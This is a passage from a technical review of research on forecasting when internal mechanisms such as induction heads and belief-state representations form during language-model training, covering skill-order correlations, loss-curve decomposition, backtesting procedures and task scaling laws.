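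A better test would also use a process other than Mess3. Farrugia-Roberts found that probe error and excess loss fall together, but did not show that better representations cause better predictions. In Mess3, the two measures are also closely related by design. The probability that the next token is A is 0.114 + 0.659b₁, where b₁ is the probability of state 1, and the same formula links B to state 2 and C to state 3. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that no linear probe can distinguish belief states from next-token probabilities in this case. A falling probe error may therefore reflect little more than better predictions.

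Shai and colleagues also trained a transformer on a process with 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). However, the researchers had to combine activations from all the layers to recover the belief states accurately. A scaling study that probed only the final layer, as Farrugia-Roberts did, could miss this representation.

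*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing work that covers several model sizes. Its training data combined five hidden processes, which a model could track separately in 10 dimensions or jointly in 242. The transformers' activations shrank to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of steps. They did so even when added noise made separate tracking less accurate, although with enough noise they later spread slowly into more dimensions. Models four times as wide gave similar results, but the comparison was qualitative and produced no formula for how timing depends on size.

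Researchers would then have to show that a pattern found in such small worlds also holds for language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) offers one way to test this. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while a hidden process with eight states subtly steered its word choices, and a new 110-million-parameter model was trained on that text. Linear probes on the new model identified the current state 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer who knew how the steering worked. Training models of several sizes on the same text and probing their checkpoints would show whether the timing of when they learn to track the hidden state follows a similar pattern in this more realistic data.

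Researchers can also test existing language models. Balcells and colleagues gave six open models, with about 2 to 9 billion parameters, long sequences from 40 hidden Markov processes. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process. Running this test on checkpoints would show when the ability develops, but the Pythia models are poorly suited to it because predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to settle and they were trained on sequences of only 2,048.

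A forecast must also allow for the possibility that a representation never forms. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026), transformers learned to predict the next state of an artificial world. They predicted the transitions in their training data perfectly, but got at most 0.4 per cent of the held-out ones right on average. Making the model 17 times larger did not help, nor did enlarging the world or training for longer. A model of the same kind reached 97 per cent with a different training objective, so a forecast based only on size and training length would have missed the most important factor, the objective.

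## Is the order of formation more predictable than the date, and does the loss curve reveal it?

For skills, the order is more predictable than the date. Language models of different sizes and families learn short tasks in a similar order, although the dates vary. Nobody has yet made the same comparison for a large set of mechanisms. The loss curve helps little with predicting order or date, because it averages many improvements. An earlier event in the same run can predict a later one better than the loss curve does, and two studies from 2026 have tested this on the parts of a circuit.

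### Ninety-one tasks in ten models

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* tests what it calls the implicit curriculum hypothesis, that models acquire skills in a stable order and learn the parts of a skill before the whole. The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that combine simple ones. In a composite task, a model might have to turn "run" into "RUNNING", or translate "hello" into French and spell the result backwards.

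The models had 410 million to 13 billion parameters and came from the Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and LLM360 families. The two LLM360 models, Amber and Crystal, have 7 billion parameters each, but Crystal's training data contained much more code. The researchers dated each skill by the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed 80 per cent. Copying came first in every model. Simple string operations and finding facts in a passage followed, then logic and world knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic.

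To compare two models, they ranked the tasks by date in each and calculated Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of tasks and d is the difference between a task's ranks in the two models. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give about 0. Over the 45 possible pairs of ten models, the mean was 0.81 and the range 0.64 to 0.93. With 91 tasks, a correlation of 0.81 means that a task's rank typically differs by about 16 places. A forecaster could therefore tell early skills from late ones, but not which of two neighbouring skills will come first.

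The order of formation agrees least between small and large models, which is the comparison a forecaster needs most. The order in OLMo 2 13B has a correlation of 0.93 with the order in OLMo 2 7B, but only 0.72 with the order in OLMo 2 1B. The correlation between OLMo 2 13B and the Pythia models rises from 0.64 for Pythia 410M to 0.83 for Pythia 12B. OLMo 2 1B agrees better with Pythia 1.4B (0.92), which was trained on different text, than with the larger models in its own family.

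Some of this agreement may reflect whether models learn a task rather than when they learn it, because all the tasks a model never learned are tied for last place. The checkpoints are also too far apart to show the order in which the earliest skills form. The researchers put the spacing at roughly 20 billion tokens, but induction heads and name-mover heads form in Pythia within the first 8 billion.

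### Parts before wholes, and the choice of threshold

In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts, as predicted. It emerged before one part in 19 cases and before both in 3, so the predicted order failed 29 per cent of the time. The three cases where it emerged before both parts all involved finding a first letter. The simple version of that task used phrases such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites used single words, so the simple task may have been harder than the composites.

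Arithmetic could also explain much of the success. If a model gets each of two steps right 85 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets both right about 72 per cent of the time. It then passes the 80 per cent threshold on each step but fails it on the composite task, even if it needs no new circuit to combine the steps.

The stable order depends on dating skills by a fixed accuracy threshold. Across nine of the models, the mean correlation between models' orders was 0.86 with a threshold of 50 per cent, and 0.79 with 80 per cent sustained over three checkpoints. The mean fell to 0.53 when the researchers instead dated each skill by when a model reached half of its own best accuracy. With four-fifths of the best accuracy, the mean was 0.50, and the orders for OLMo 2 13B and Pythia 1.4B were almost unrelated (0.08).

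The researchers' explanation is that a relative threshold can be meaningless for a weak model. If its accuracy on a task peaks at 10 per cent, it passes a threshold of half its best at only 5 per cent. They suggest that a fixed threshold marks the point where the computation starts to work, plausibly because a circuit has formed. But they did not look for circuits, and the shared order may largely be a ranking of tasks by difficulty, since easy tasks pass a fixed threshold early in every model and hard tasks pass it late or never.

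### Predicting a learning curve from function vectors

The same researchers found that a model's internal representation of a task contains information about how its accuracy on that task developed. They represented each task with a function vector. To compute one, they gave the model prompts with a few worked examples and a new input, then averaged its activations at the last position, where it is about to answer, over the prompts it answered correctly. For most models they used the residual stream after one layer, but for OLMo 2 13B they used the outputs of a small set of attention heads.

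They measured the similarity of two tasks by

K(v_i, v_j) = exp(−‖v_i − v_j‖² / 2s²)

where v_i and v_j are the function vectors and s sets the scale. Two vectors a distance s apart have a similarity of 0.61, and at twice that distance it is 0.14. The researchers then left out one composite task at a time and predicted its accuracy at step t as a weighted sum:

predicted accuracy(t) = Σ w_j a_j(t)

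Here a_j(t) is the model's accuracy on another task at the same step. The weights come from a regression based on the similarities, so tasks with similar vectors generally get more weight.

Across nine models, the mean R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, and predicted accuracy was off by 7 to 20 percentage points on average. In OLMo 2 7B, the R² was 0.99 for translating French into English capitals but only 0.51 for translating English into French capitals.

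R² here is a squared correlation, so a predicted curve with the right shape can score well even if its height is wrong. When the prediction used only simple tasks, the average error grew by 13.5 points, while R² fell in seven models and rose slightly in the other two. The simple tasks contain much of the information about when a composite skill improves, but less about how good the model becomes at it. The researchers also dropped tasks with almost flat curves, so the results provide little evidence about predicting which skills will never appear.

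This method estimates learning curves that nobody measured. It cannot predict future ones, because it needs the accuracy on the other tasks at the same training step and a model that can already do the task. It also predicts skills from internal representations, whereas forecasting a mechanism means predicting the internal structure itself.

### The same phases without attention

Models also share an order at the level of single words. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared transformers with Mamba and RWKV models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of attending to earlier tokens. They trained six models of each kind, with 130 to 169 million parameters, on the same text in the same order. They also included the Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and two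 sizes of GPT-2, for a total of 1,418 checkpoints.

At each checkpoint, they tried to explain the log-probability the model gave to each word in tens of thousands of sentences, using

ln p = b₀ + b₁ × ln(frequency) + b₂ × ln(5-gram probability) + b₃ × similarity

The 5-gram probability estimates how often the word follows the four words before it in a large text collection. Similarity measures how close the word's meaning is to that of its context. The coefficients changed in three phases in every model:

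1. The weight on frequency rises sharply, so the model mostly predicts common words.
2. The weight on frequency falls and the weight on 5-gram probability rises, as the model makes more use of the preceding words.
3. Both weights change more slowly and begin to level off.

At the peak of the first phase, the formula explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' predictions. Mamba and RWKV go through the phases without attention heads, so the phases cannot depend on an attention circuit. Two models can therefore change behaviour in the same way but form different mechanisms, so a successful forecast of the phases would not predict any particular circuit.

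The dates of the phases varied. Larger Pythia models generally reached them earlier than smaller ones, but the larger GPT-2 model reached them later than the smaller one. Counting in tokens instead of steps did not make the dates agree. The models trained on OpenWebText, which include both GPT-2 sizes, processed about 0.5 million tokens per step, a quarter as many as Pythia. If the phases depended on tokens alone, these models would have needed four times as many steps as Pythia, but they generally needed fewer. Aoyama and colleagues' formula, which applies only to induction heads, would predict about twice as many steps with these batch and context sizes. The difference in training text may explain some of the gap.

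### Is timing independent of model size?

Induction heads have been found to begin forming at about the same point in models of 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, but results from repeated training runs limit what we can conclude from this. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* covers ten training runs of each Pythia size from 14 to 410 million parameters. On average, larger models learned to repeat a pattern from the prompt earlier, as they did with indirect object identification. The date when models learned to repeat the pattern also varied between runs of the same size, and some of the smallest models never learned it.

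Both findings can be true because they concern different events. Aoyama and colleagues dated the start of the rise in a head's score, while the Pythia study dated when the right answer became the model's top prediction, which is a stricter test. If heads start to form at the same time in two models but strengthen faster in the larger one, the larger model will pass the stricter test first. The size ranges also differ. Tigges and colleagues found that beyond a certain size, larger models no longer learned most tasks faster, and the new comparison ends at 410 million parameters.

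The evidence therefore supports the claim that induction heads start to form at the same token count regardless of model size, and that this is roughly true of a few other heads in Pythia. It doesn't support a general rule that covers all internal changes. Forecasts of abilities and word-level behaviour should include a term for size, estimated from the data, which may turn out to be zero.

### Why would the order be stable?

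One explanation is that models learn the most frequently useful things first. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory of why loss falls so smoothly. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned a given quantum or not. They rank the quanta by how often each is useful, and assume that the k-th is useful on a share of the text proportional to

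p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

If learning a quantum reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, the individual drops in loss add up to a power law, and a model that has learned the first n quanta has an excess loss proportional to n^−α.

The theory also implies that if the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it is useful, the k-th quantum takes k^(α+1) times as long to learn as the first. With α at 0.4, the tenth takes 25 times as long and the hundredth 631 times. This resembles the co-occurrence rule for factual relations.

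A different theory of training can predict this same order but different dates. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a "Domino" model in which, with an adaptive optimizer, the time to learn the k-th skill is proportional to k. The hundredth skill would then take 100 times as long as the first, instead of 631. Under either theory, the frequencies alone are enough to forecast the order.

If frequency and difficulty determine the order, skills that are equal in both should come in a random order. The study of sparse attention patterns provides a test. It trained a one-layer transformer to compute 16 output bits, each of which depended on three of the 16 input bits. Runs with different random seeds learned the 16 rules in different orders and at different times. Grammatical structures differ in frequency and complexity, and *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) found that models learned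 them in a consistent order across runs. Within 100 steps, models learned which verbs take an object. They learned finer classes of verbs after that, and relative clauses only after 1,000 steps. The paper acknowledges that frequency alone might explain this order.

### How a smooth loss curve hides separate events

Michaud and colleagues demonstrated their theory on an artificial dataset of 500 tasks, some much more common than others. In each task, the model had to work out whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. The loss on each task stayed flat, dropped quickly and levelled off again. The drops came at different times, so the total loss fell smoothly. On real text, the loss of Pythia models on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once, which suggests that most predictions depend on several quanta.

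Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for similar drops during real training runs. They followed the loss on individual tokens in a model with 1.5 billion parameters as it trained on 300 billion tokens, and fitted each curve with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

loss(t) = final loss + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

Here Δ is the size of the drop, λ its steepness and τ the time of its midpoint, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The average shapes of the drops were nearly identical when aligned by their midpoints. The number of tokens learned at each time fell off roughly as a power law. One shared shape and these learning times were enough to reconstruct how fast the total loss fell. The same method worked across different amounts of data and model sizes, in more than 110 runs with up to about 6 billion parameters.

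The model learned common tokens before rare ones, and tokens it could predict from a short context before those that needed a long one. It learned books and general web text early and code last. On an artificial arithmetic task, two models trained on different proportions of easy and hard problems learned the same examples in similar orders, with a correlation of 0.87, though the agreement was weaker for examples learned later.

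A sigmoid fit gives a midpoint even for a token whose loss falls in several stages, so these results don't show whether each token has a single learning event. A token's learning event is also not the same as a mechanism forming, because an induction head can improve predictions on many tokens at once, and the prediction of one token can depend on several mechanisms.

### Adding up four sigmoids

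An invented example shows what the total loss hides. A model's test text consists of four equal groups of tokens, A, B, C and D. The loss on each group falls from 4 to 2 along a sigmoid, with midpoints at 20, 30, 40 and 50 billion training tokens respectively. All four sigmoids have the same steepness (λ = 1/3 per billion tokens), so most of each drop happens within about 13 billion tokens.

| Billion tokens | A | B | C | D | Average loss |
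|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.00 | 3.93 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.73 |
| 25 | 2.32 | 3.68 | 3.99 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| 30 | 2.07 | 3.00 | 3.93 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| 35 | 2.01 | 2.32 | 3.68 | 3.99 | 3.00 |
| 40 | 2.00 | 2.07 | 3.00 | 3.93 | 2.75 |
| 45 | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.32 | 3.68 | 2.50 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.07 | 3.00 | 2.27 |

Between 25 and 45 billion tokens, the average falls in an almost straight line, by 0.25 every 5 billion tokens. Spacing the later events further apart would bend the line into the familiar flattening curve.

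Suppose that C contains repeated phrases and D contains computer code. If the model learned the code first, the columns for C and D would swap and the average would be the same at every point. We therefore can't tell from the average which group the model will learn next, and we can tell almost nothing about when. At 25 billion tokens, group D has lowered the average by about 0.0001. Moving D's midpoint from 50 to 60 billion tokens would remove that contribution, a change far too small to detect in a real loss curve.

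A separate loss curve for each group of examples would solve the first problem, if we knew how to form the groups. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method that finds them automatically. It splits changes in loss among directions in the space of the model's weights, then groups examples whose loss changes in similar ways. In models trained on arithmetic and English, the groups corresponded to interpretable breakthroughs that were not visible in the total loss. But the method needs to see the changes before it can group the examples, so it is more useful for explaining a past run than for forecasting the rest of a current one.

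### Updating a forecast during the run

A developer who has forecast two events can use the first to correct the forecast of the second. On a logarithmic scale, with forecasts F₁ and F₂ and the first event observed at T₁, the standard correction is

ln F₂′ = ln F₂ + r × (s₂/s₁) × (ln T₁ − ln F₁)

where s₁ and s₂ are the typical errors of the two forecasts and r is the correlation between those errors. Suppose the forecasts are 2 billion tokens for induction heads and 4 billion for name-mover heads, the typical errors are equal and r is 0.8. If induction heads form at 3 billion tokens, the new forecast for name-mover heads is 4 × 1.5^0.8, or about 5.5 billion, and its typical error shrinks by 40 per cent. If r is 0, the forecast stays at 4 billion. A stable order alone would tell the developer only that name-mover heads will form some time after 3 billion.

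In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in random seed, on an artificial language with repeated passages. The models learned to copy repeated text after 5,650 to 7,400 steps, whereas a formula based on batch and context size would give all 30 the same date. The time at which each model formed a previous-token head, one part of the induction circuit, almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models learned to copy (ρ = 0.977), with a median warning of 975 steps.

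An alarm based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, even though Howe chose its threshold with hindsight. But it gave a median warning of only 50 steps. In these simple models, the loss curve revealed the event, but only as it was happening.

Howe then predicted that copying would emerge 825 to 1,125 steps after the previous-token head. This was right in all 10 new runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. It failed when Howe halved either the learning rate or the batch size, which more than doubled the gap. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, copying emerged at about 1.19 times the step at which the early signal appeared.

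In a further test at a new learning rate, all five runs fell within the predicted range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the early signal. For a signal at step 5,400, that range runs from about step 6,000 to 7,300, which covers most of the variation among the original 30 runs. The proportional rule is therefore more useful for adjusting to new settings than for telling apart runs with the same settings.

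The early signal can also appear in models that never develop induction. Howe built a language in which knowing the previous token was useful in itself, and trained ten models that could not develop induction. Previous-token heads formed in all ten, so the rule wrongly predicted induction every time. These errors disappeared when the rule also required the first signs of copying. Ordinary text is probably closer to this second language.

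Public checkpoints confirm the order but are too sparse to test the timing rule. In Pythia, previous-token heads had partly formed by 1.07 billion tokens, when Howe found an induction score of only 0.019, but the score was 0.93 at the next checkpoint. The rise therefore began after 1.07 billion tokens, which confirms that the batch-and-context formula's prediction for Pythia is too early.

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, tried to date events in public models. Dong argues that a circuit does almost nothing until its last parts are in place, which would explain why a skill's own accuracy gives little warning. In Pythia, removing one part of a circuit left a median of 17 per cent of the ability. Dong fitted a timing formula to five Pythia models, fixed its constants, and applied it to six other Pythia and OLMo models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The formula predicted the ability's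 date from an earlier component, while the ability was still flat, with a median error of 5 per cent. Other ways of defining the date gave errors of 4 to 13 per cent, and replacing the early component with random heads gave an error of 42.5 per cent. But Pythia's early checkpoints are a factor of two apart, so the 5 per cent error depends heavily on how Dong estimated dates between them.

Both studies use a part of a circuit that has already formed to predict when the whole circuit will start to work. Neither uses one mechanism to update the forecast for a separate one, as the example with name-mover heads does. Researchers could measure r for such a pair using the ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes. The best candidates would be two mechanisms that form after about 20 billion tokens, because from then on the gap between checkpoints is at most a tenth of the formation date.

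## How can a forecast from small models be tested, and where does it fail?

To test a forecast fairly, researchers have to fit it to small models and record when they expect the mechanism to form in a larger one, with an uncertainty interval, before they look at the larger model. No published forecast of a mechanism appears to have had this kind of test, called a backtest, across a large gap in model size. Researchers have run similar tests on forecasts of benchmark scores, with mixed results, and the failures suggest how forecasts of mechanisms could go wrong.

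### A procedure

1. Choose the score, the threshold and a deadline, such as "the best prefix-matching score reaches 0.2 within 100 billion tokens". A fixed threshold is safer than a share of each run's own maximum. Howe tried the second kind of rule twice, and outliers spoiled the dates both times.
2. Train a ladder of at least four model sizes, with several random seeds per size, on the data and context length planned for the large model. Save checkpoints often around the expected date.
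3. Choose the training clock. Repeat one size with another batch size and see whether steps, tokens or something in between gives the most consistent dates.
4. Fit a few simple formulas to all but the largest size in the ladder, keep the one that best predicts that size, and refit it to the whole ladder.
5. Publish the formula, the predicted date, its interval and the baselines, with a timestamp, before anyone has scored the large model.
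6. Score the large model once, using the same code. Report the error, whether the interval covered the result, and how the baselines did.

The natural measure of error is

error = ln(forecast ÷ observed)

with both dates in tokens. An error of 0.69 means that the forecast was too late by a factor of two, and −0.69 that it was too early by the same factor. The simplest baseline is the date from the largest model in the ladder. For induction heads, the batch-and-context formula is another obvious candidate to test.

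### An example with invented numbers

A developer plans a model with 12.8 billion parameters and wants to know when a certain attention head will form. Five runs at each of four smaller sizes give these average dates:

| Parameters | Formation point (billion tokens) |
|---|---|
| 50 million | 8.0 |
| 200 million | 6.8 |
| 800 million | 6.0 |
| 3.2 billion | 5.0 |

On logarithmic scales, the best straight line through these points falls by 0.154 for each fourfold increase in size. Extending it one more step gives a forecast of 4.33 billion tokens.

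Suppose individual runs differ from the line by about 12 per cent. Uncertainty about the line itself raises the expected error for one new run to about 14 per cent, and a 90 per cent interval extends 0.24 either side of the forecast on the log scale. The developer therefore predicts that the head will form between 3.4 and 5.5 billion tokens. In the large model, it forms at 5.2 billion.

| Rule | Forecast (billion tokens) | Error in log tokens |
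|---|---|---|
| Fitted line | 4.33 | −0.18 |
| Same token count as the last model | 5.00 | −0.04 |
| Average of the ladder | 6.36 | +0.20 |

The interval covered the result, but the developer's forecast would have been closer if it had simply reused the date from the last model. The trend may still be real, because the fitted line would have been the closer of the two if the head had formed before about 4.65 billion tokens, and another random seed could easily have made that difference. The developer also can't tell from one large run whether the intervals are reliable, since a 90 per cent interval should miss one time in ten. Testing that would take forecasts for several mechanisms or several large models.

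The ladder takes little compute because the head forms early, so the small runs can be short. If each stops at 10 billion tokens, all 20 together use about 0.3 per cent of the compute needed to train the large model on 5 trillion tokens. The small runs should still follow the warm-up and learning-rate schedule planned for the long run, even though they stop early.

### Which published results are backtests?

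Aoyama and colleagues checked their formula by cross-validation across all 35 models, without holding out the largest ones. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* held out tasks rather than models. Neither result shows how well a forecast from small models works on a larger one.

Howe's tests of induction come closest. Howe fixed the rule, recorded it in a public code repository before the new runs existed, and scored those runs once. But the repository was Howe's own, so no third party held the prediction. The new models were also about the same size as the old ones, with activation vectors of at most 320 numbers instead of 256. Like Dong's formula, the rule needs an early signal from the run it is predicting, so it can't be used to forecast a date before that run starts.

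Howe also tested for false alarms. A backtest on successful runs would miss these, because a rule that always predicts induction "soon" would be right about every model that develops it. Howe trained 15 models that could not develop induction, ten on text without repetition and five with only one layer. The early signal appeared in none of them, although it later failed on a language designed to make it fail.

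### Task scaling laws

Researchers have backtested forecasts of benchmark scores across model sizes. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters to predict the accuracy of two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Training the 16 small models took about 1 per cent of the compute used for the two large ones.

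The prediction has two steps. The first uses the familiar loss law, fitted to the loss on the correct answers instead of on general text. The second converts that loss, L, into accuracy:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

where a, b, k and L₀ are fitted separately for each task. The predictions for both models were within 2 percentage points on four tasks, and the average error over all eight was about 4 points. Predicting accuracy directly from model size and training tokens gave average errors of more than 30 points. A forecast of a mechanism may likewise work better through a smoothly changing intermediate quantity, such as the strength of one part of the circuit.

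Forecast errors tended to be larger on tasks where a small model's loss fluctuated more between its last checkpoints, with a correlation of 0.82. A forecaster could therefore widen the forecast interval for those tasks before seeing the large model's results.

But Bhagia and colleagues had left two noisy tasks out of their main set, and performance is much less predictable across a broader selection. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the others, performance fell with scale, changed direction, jumped, or showed no clear trend. CommonsenseQA changed direction in one study but followed a clean trend in another with a different set-up. A few successful forecasts are therefore weak evidence that the next task will be predictable, and the same caution should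 apply to forecasts about mechanisms.

Some apparent jumps come from measurements that are too coarse. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let small models attempt each problem up to 100,000 times and estimated the success rate as

success rate = r / K

where K is the number of attempts needed for r successes. Models that would normally score zero turned out to succeed about once in 100,000 attempts, and this rate rose steadily with size. From models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers predicted the code-writing score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model with a deviation of only 0.05 per cent. That is an excellent result, but the larger model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest one in the fit.

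*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formulas with a neural network trained to forecast accuracy. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic formulas, and it also worked on model families it was not trained on. However, it extends accuracy curves that have already begun, so it is better suited to updating a forecast than to making one before a model's training begins.

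### Predicting emergence by fine-tuning

Small models often score no better than chance on a task, which leaves no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got around this by training such models further on examples of the task. The fine-tuned models began to improve at a higher pretraining loss, meaning earlier in their development, and more examples moved this point further. The researchers modelled performance as

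performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

E = k × (ln D)^α + C

where L is the pretraining loss, E is the loss at which improvement begins, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. After fitting these equations, they reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the predicted E for a model without fine-tuning.

They fitted the equations to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and compared the results with 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss. They also left out the later checkpoints to find how far ahead the method could predict emergence. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it could do so from models trained with 4.3 times less compute. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, a set of maths problems, and 2.3 and 1.9 for the other two benchmarks.

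A prediction with an error of 0.1 could count as a success even if it was wrong about the necessary model size by a factor of three. According to the refitted loss law, models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters differ in loss by about 0.1 if they train on the same number of tokens. Snell and colleagues also compared several versions of their equations on the same four benchmarks, so the test was not blind. They forecast that Llama 2 models would begin to solve problems from a hard coding benchmark at about 325 billion parameters, but they could not check this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

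Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or reveals an ability that was already there. If the circuit exists before fine-tuning, the method predicts when a model will start to use it without fine-tuning, which could be long after the circuit formed. Measuring the circuit before and after fine-tuning would show which explanation is right.

### Easy and hard questions

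An average can also hide opposite trends. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and several other benchmarks and grouped the questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on easy questions improved and then declined, while performance on hard ones declined and then improved. These changes roughly cancelled out until performance on easy questions began to improve again, at about the point where overall accuracy rose sharply. On one hard question, which asked where heat "doesn't" flow, small models tended to overlook the negation.

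Wu and Lo predicted a jump in performance by fitting separate curves to easy and hard questions, using only models below the jump, and averaging the curves. The method captured the jump well on three benchmarks. But they chose which models to include by locating the jump by hand in the full results, which a forecaster wouldn't have. Grouping test items is still useful for forecasting mechanisms, for example when common and rare facts become linearly represented at different times.

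According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about how predictable sudden gains in ability are, and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

### Mechanisms that small models never form

Some small models lack the capacity to form a given mechanism. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. No one-layer model could do it, however wide. A forecaster who had only such models would have no formation times to fit.

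More often, only some of the small runs fail, as with the smallest Pythia models in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. If a forecaster drops the failures, the small models look faster than they are because only the faster runs remain. The forecaster should instead record each failure as "later than the end of training, or never". Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a study, can include such results in the fit.

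A more sensitive score sometimes helps. Small models can't reliably answer multiple-choice questions by giving a letter. Bhagia and colleagues say this ability appears only at several billion parameters, so they compared the losses on the full text of each answer, which works at every size in their model ladder. For induction heads, the prefix-matching score is similarly sensitive.

If no small model shows any sign of the mechanism, we can conclude only that it has not formed under the conditions tested. The same is true if the small runs end too soon. In one OLMo 2 model, for example, retrieval heads increased late in training.

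### Different results from different seeds

Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models of each size on the addition task, changing only the random seed. At many sizes, the models formed two clusters, one that could add longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. Someone who trained one model per size could see a sudden jump or a smooth trend, depending on the seeds.

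They found a similar split in language models. Training 200 large models from scratch would have been too expensive, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models and trained each one further with 80 different seeds. When 10 per cent of the new training data came from MMLU, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at least 25 per cent, which is the score expected from guessing. Models with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around 25 per cent or above. The two clusters also appeared in the loss, so the way accuracy is scored was not their only cause. This experiment is weaker evidence about pretraining than the first, because most of each model was already trained.

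Seeds made much less difference to induction heads in the runs by Aoyama and colleagues. Other mechanisms may not be as consistent, and a few successful runs are weak evidence that they are. If a mechanism forms in all five runs of one model size, the failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ten successful runs lower that limit to 26 per cent.

The forecast should therefore give a probability that the mechanism will form by the deadline and an interval for the date if it does. Zhao and colleagues recommend separating the two for abilities as well. Because the probability changed gradually in most of their experiments, a forecaster can estimate it by fitting one curve to all the runs in the ladder.

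### Changes between the small and large runs

Developers usually change other settings when they scale up a model. In Bhagia and colleagues' ladder, batch size rose from 128 sequences in the smallest model to 2,048 in the largest target. The ladder still worked for forecasting accuracy at the end of training, but the batch-and-context formula implies that induction heads would form after almost six times as many tokens in that target as in the smallest model, even if model size has no effect. A forecaster who fitted formation times to model size alone would wrongly attribute this delay to size.

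Poor tuning can also distort the ladder. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted loss laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. With 4 combinations of training settings per size, they could see no law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are harder to tune because fewer settings work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. The same study found that laws fitted to different samples of runs agreed near the data but diverged far beyond it. Nobody has measured how tuning affects when mechanisms form, but the learning rate probably influences this as well as the loss.

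New kinds of training are harder to allow for. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that a method calibrated on earlier models underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models from early 2025. Howe found a related problem in small networks that memorize their training data long before they can handle new examples. The monitor that best avoided false alarms in familiar runs no longer gave advance warning when the training method changed, because it relied on features that the change disrupted.

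A single correction factor is unlikely to solve this. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly* also tested models first trained on artificial data, either nested brackets or patterns generated by simple rules. These models usually learned to repeat a phrase from the prompt earlier, but they did not consistently learn to continue a numbered list earlier. The result is tentative because it comes from only four seeds.

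It is safest to use the same data, architecture and schedule for the small models and the large one. If the large run needs a change, the developer should make the same change in several small runs, measure how much it shifts when each mechanism forms, and refit the forecast. The developer should also widen the forecast interval, because the change may have a different effect in a larger model.

### The same behaviour from different mechanisms

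Models can give the same answers for different reasons. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted two rules, one based on grammatical structure and one on word order. They then tested the models on sentences where only the structural rule gives the right answer.

In one experiment, three-layer models mostly scored around 70 per cent on these sentences and followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they had learned the word-order rule. A forecast based on the three-layer models would predict gradual improvement and miss the possibility that a particular run learns the wrong rule completely.

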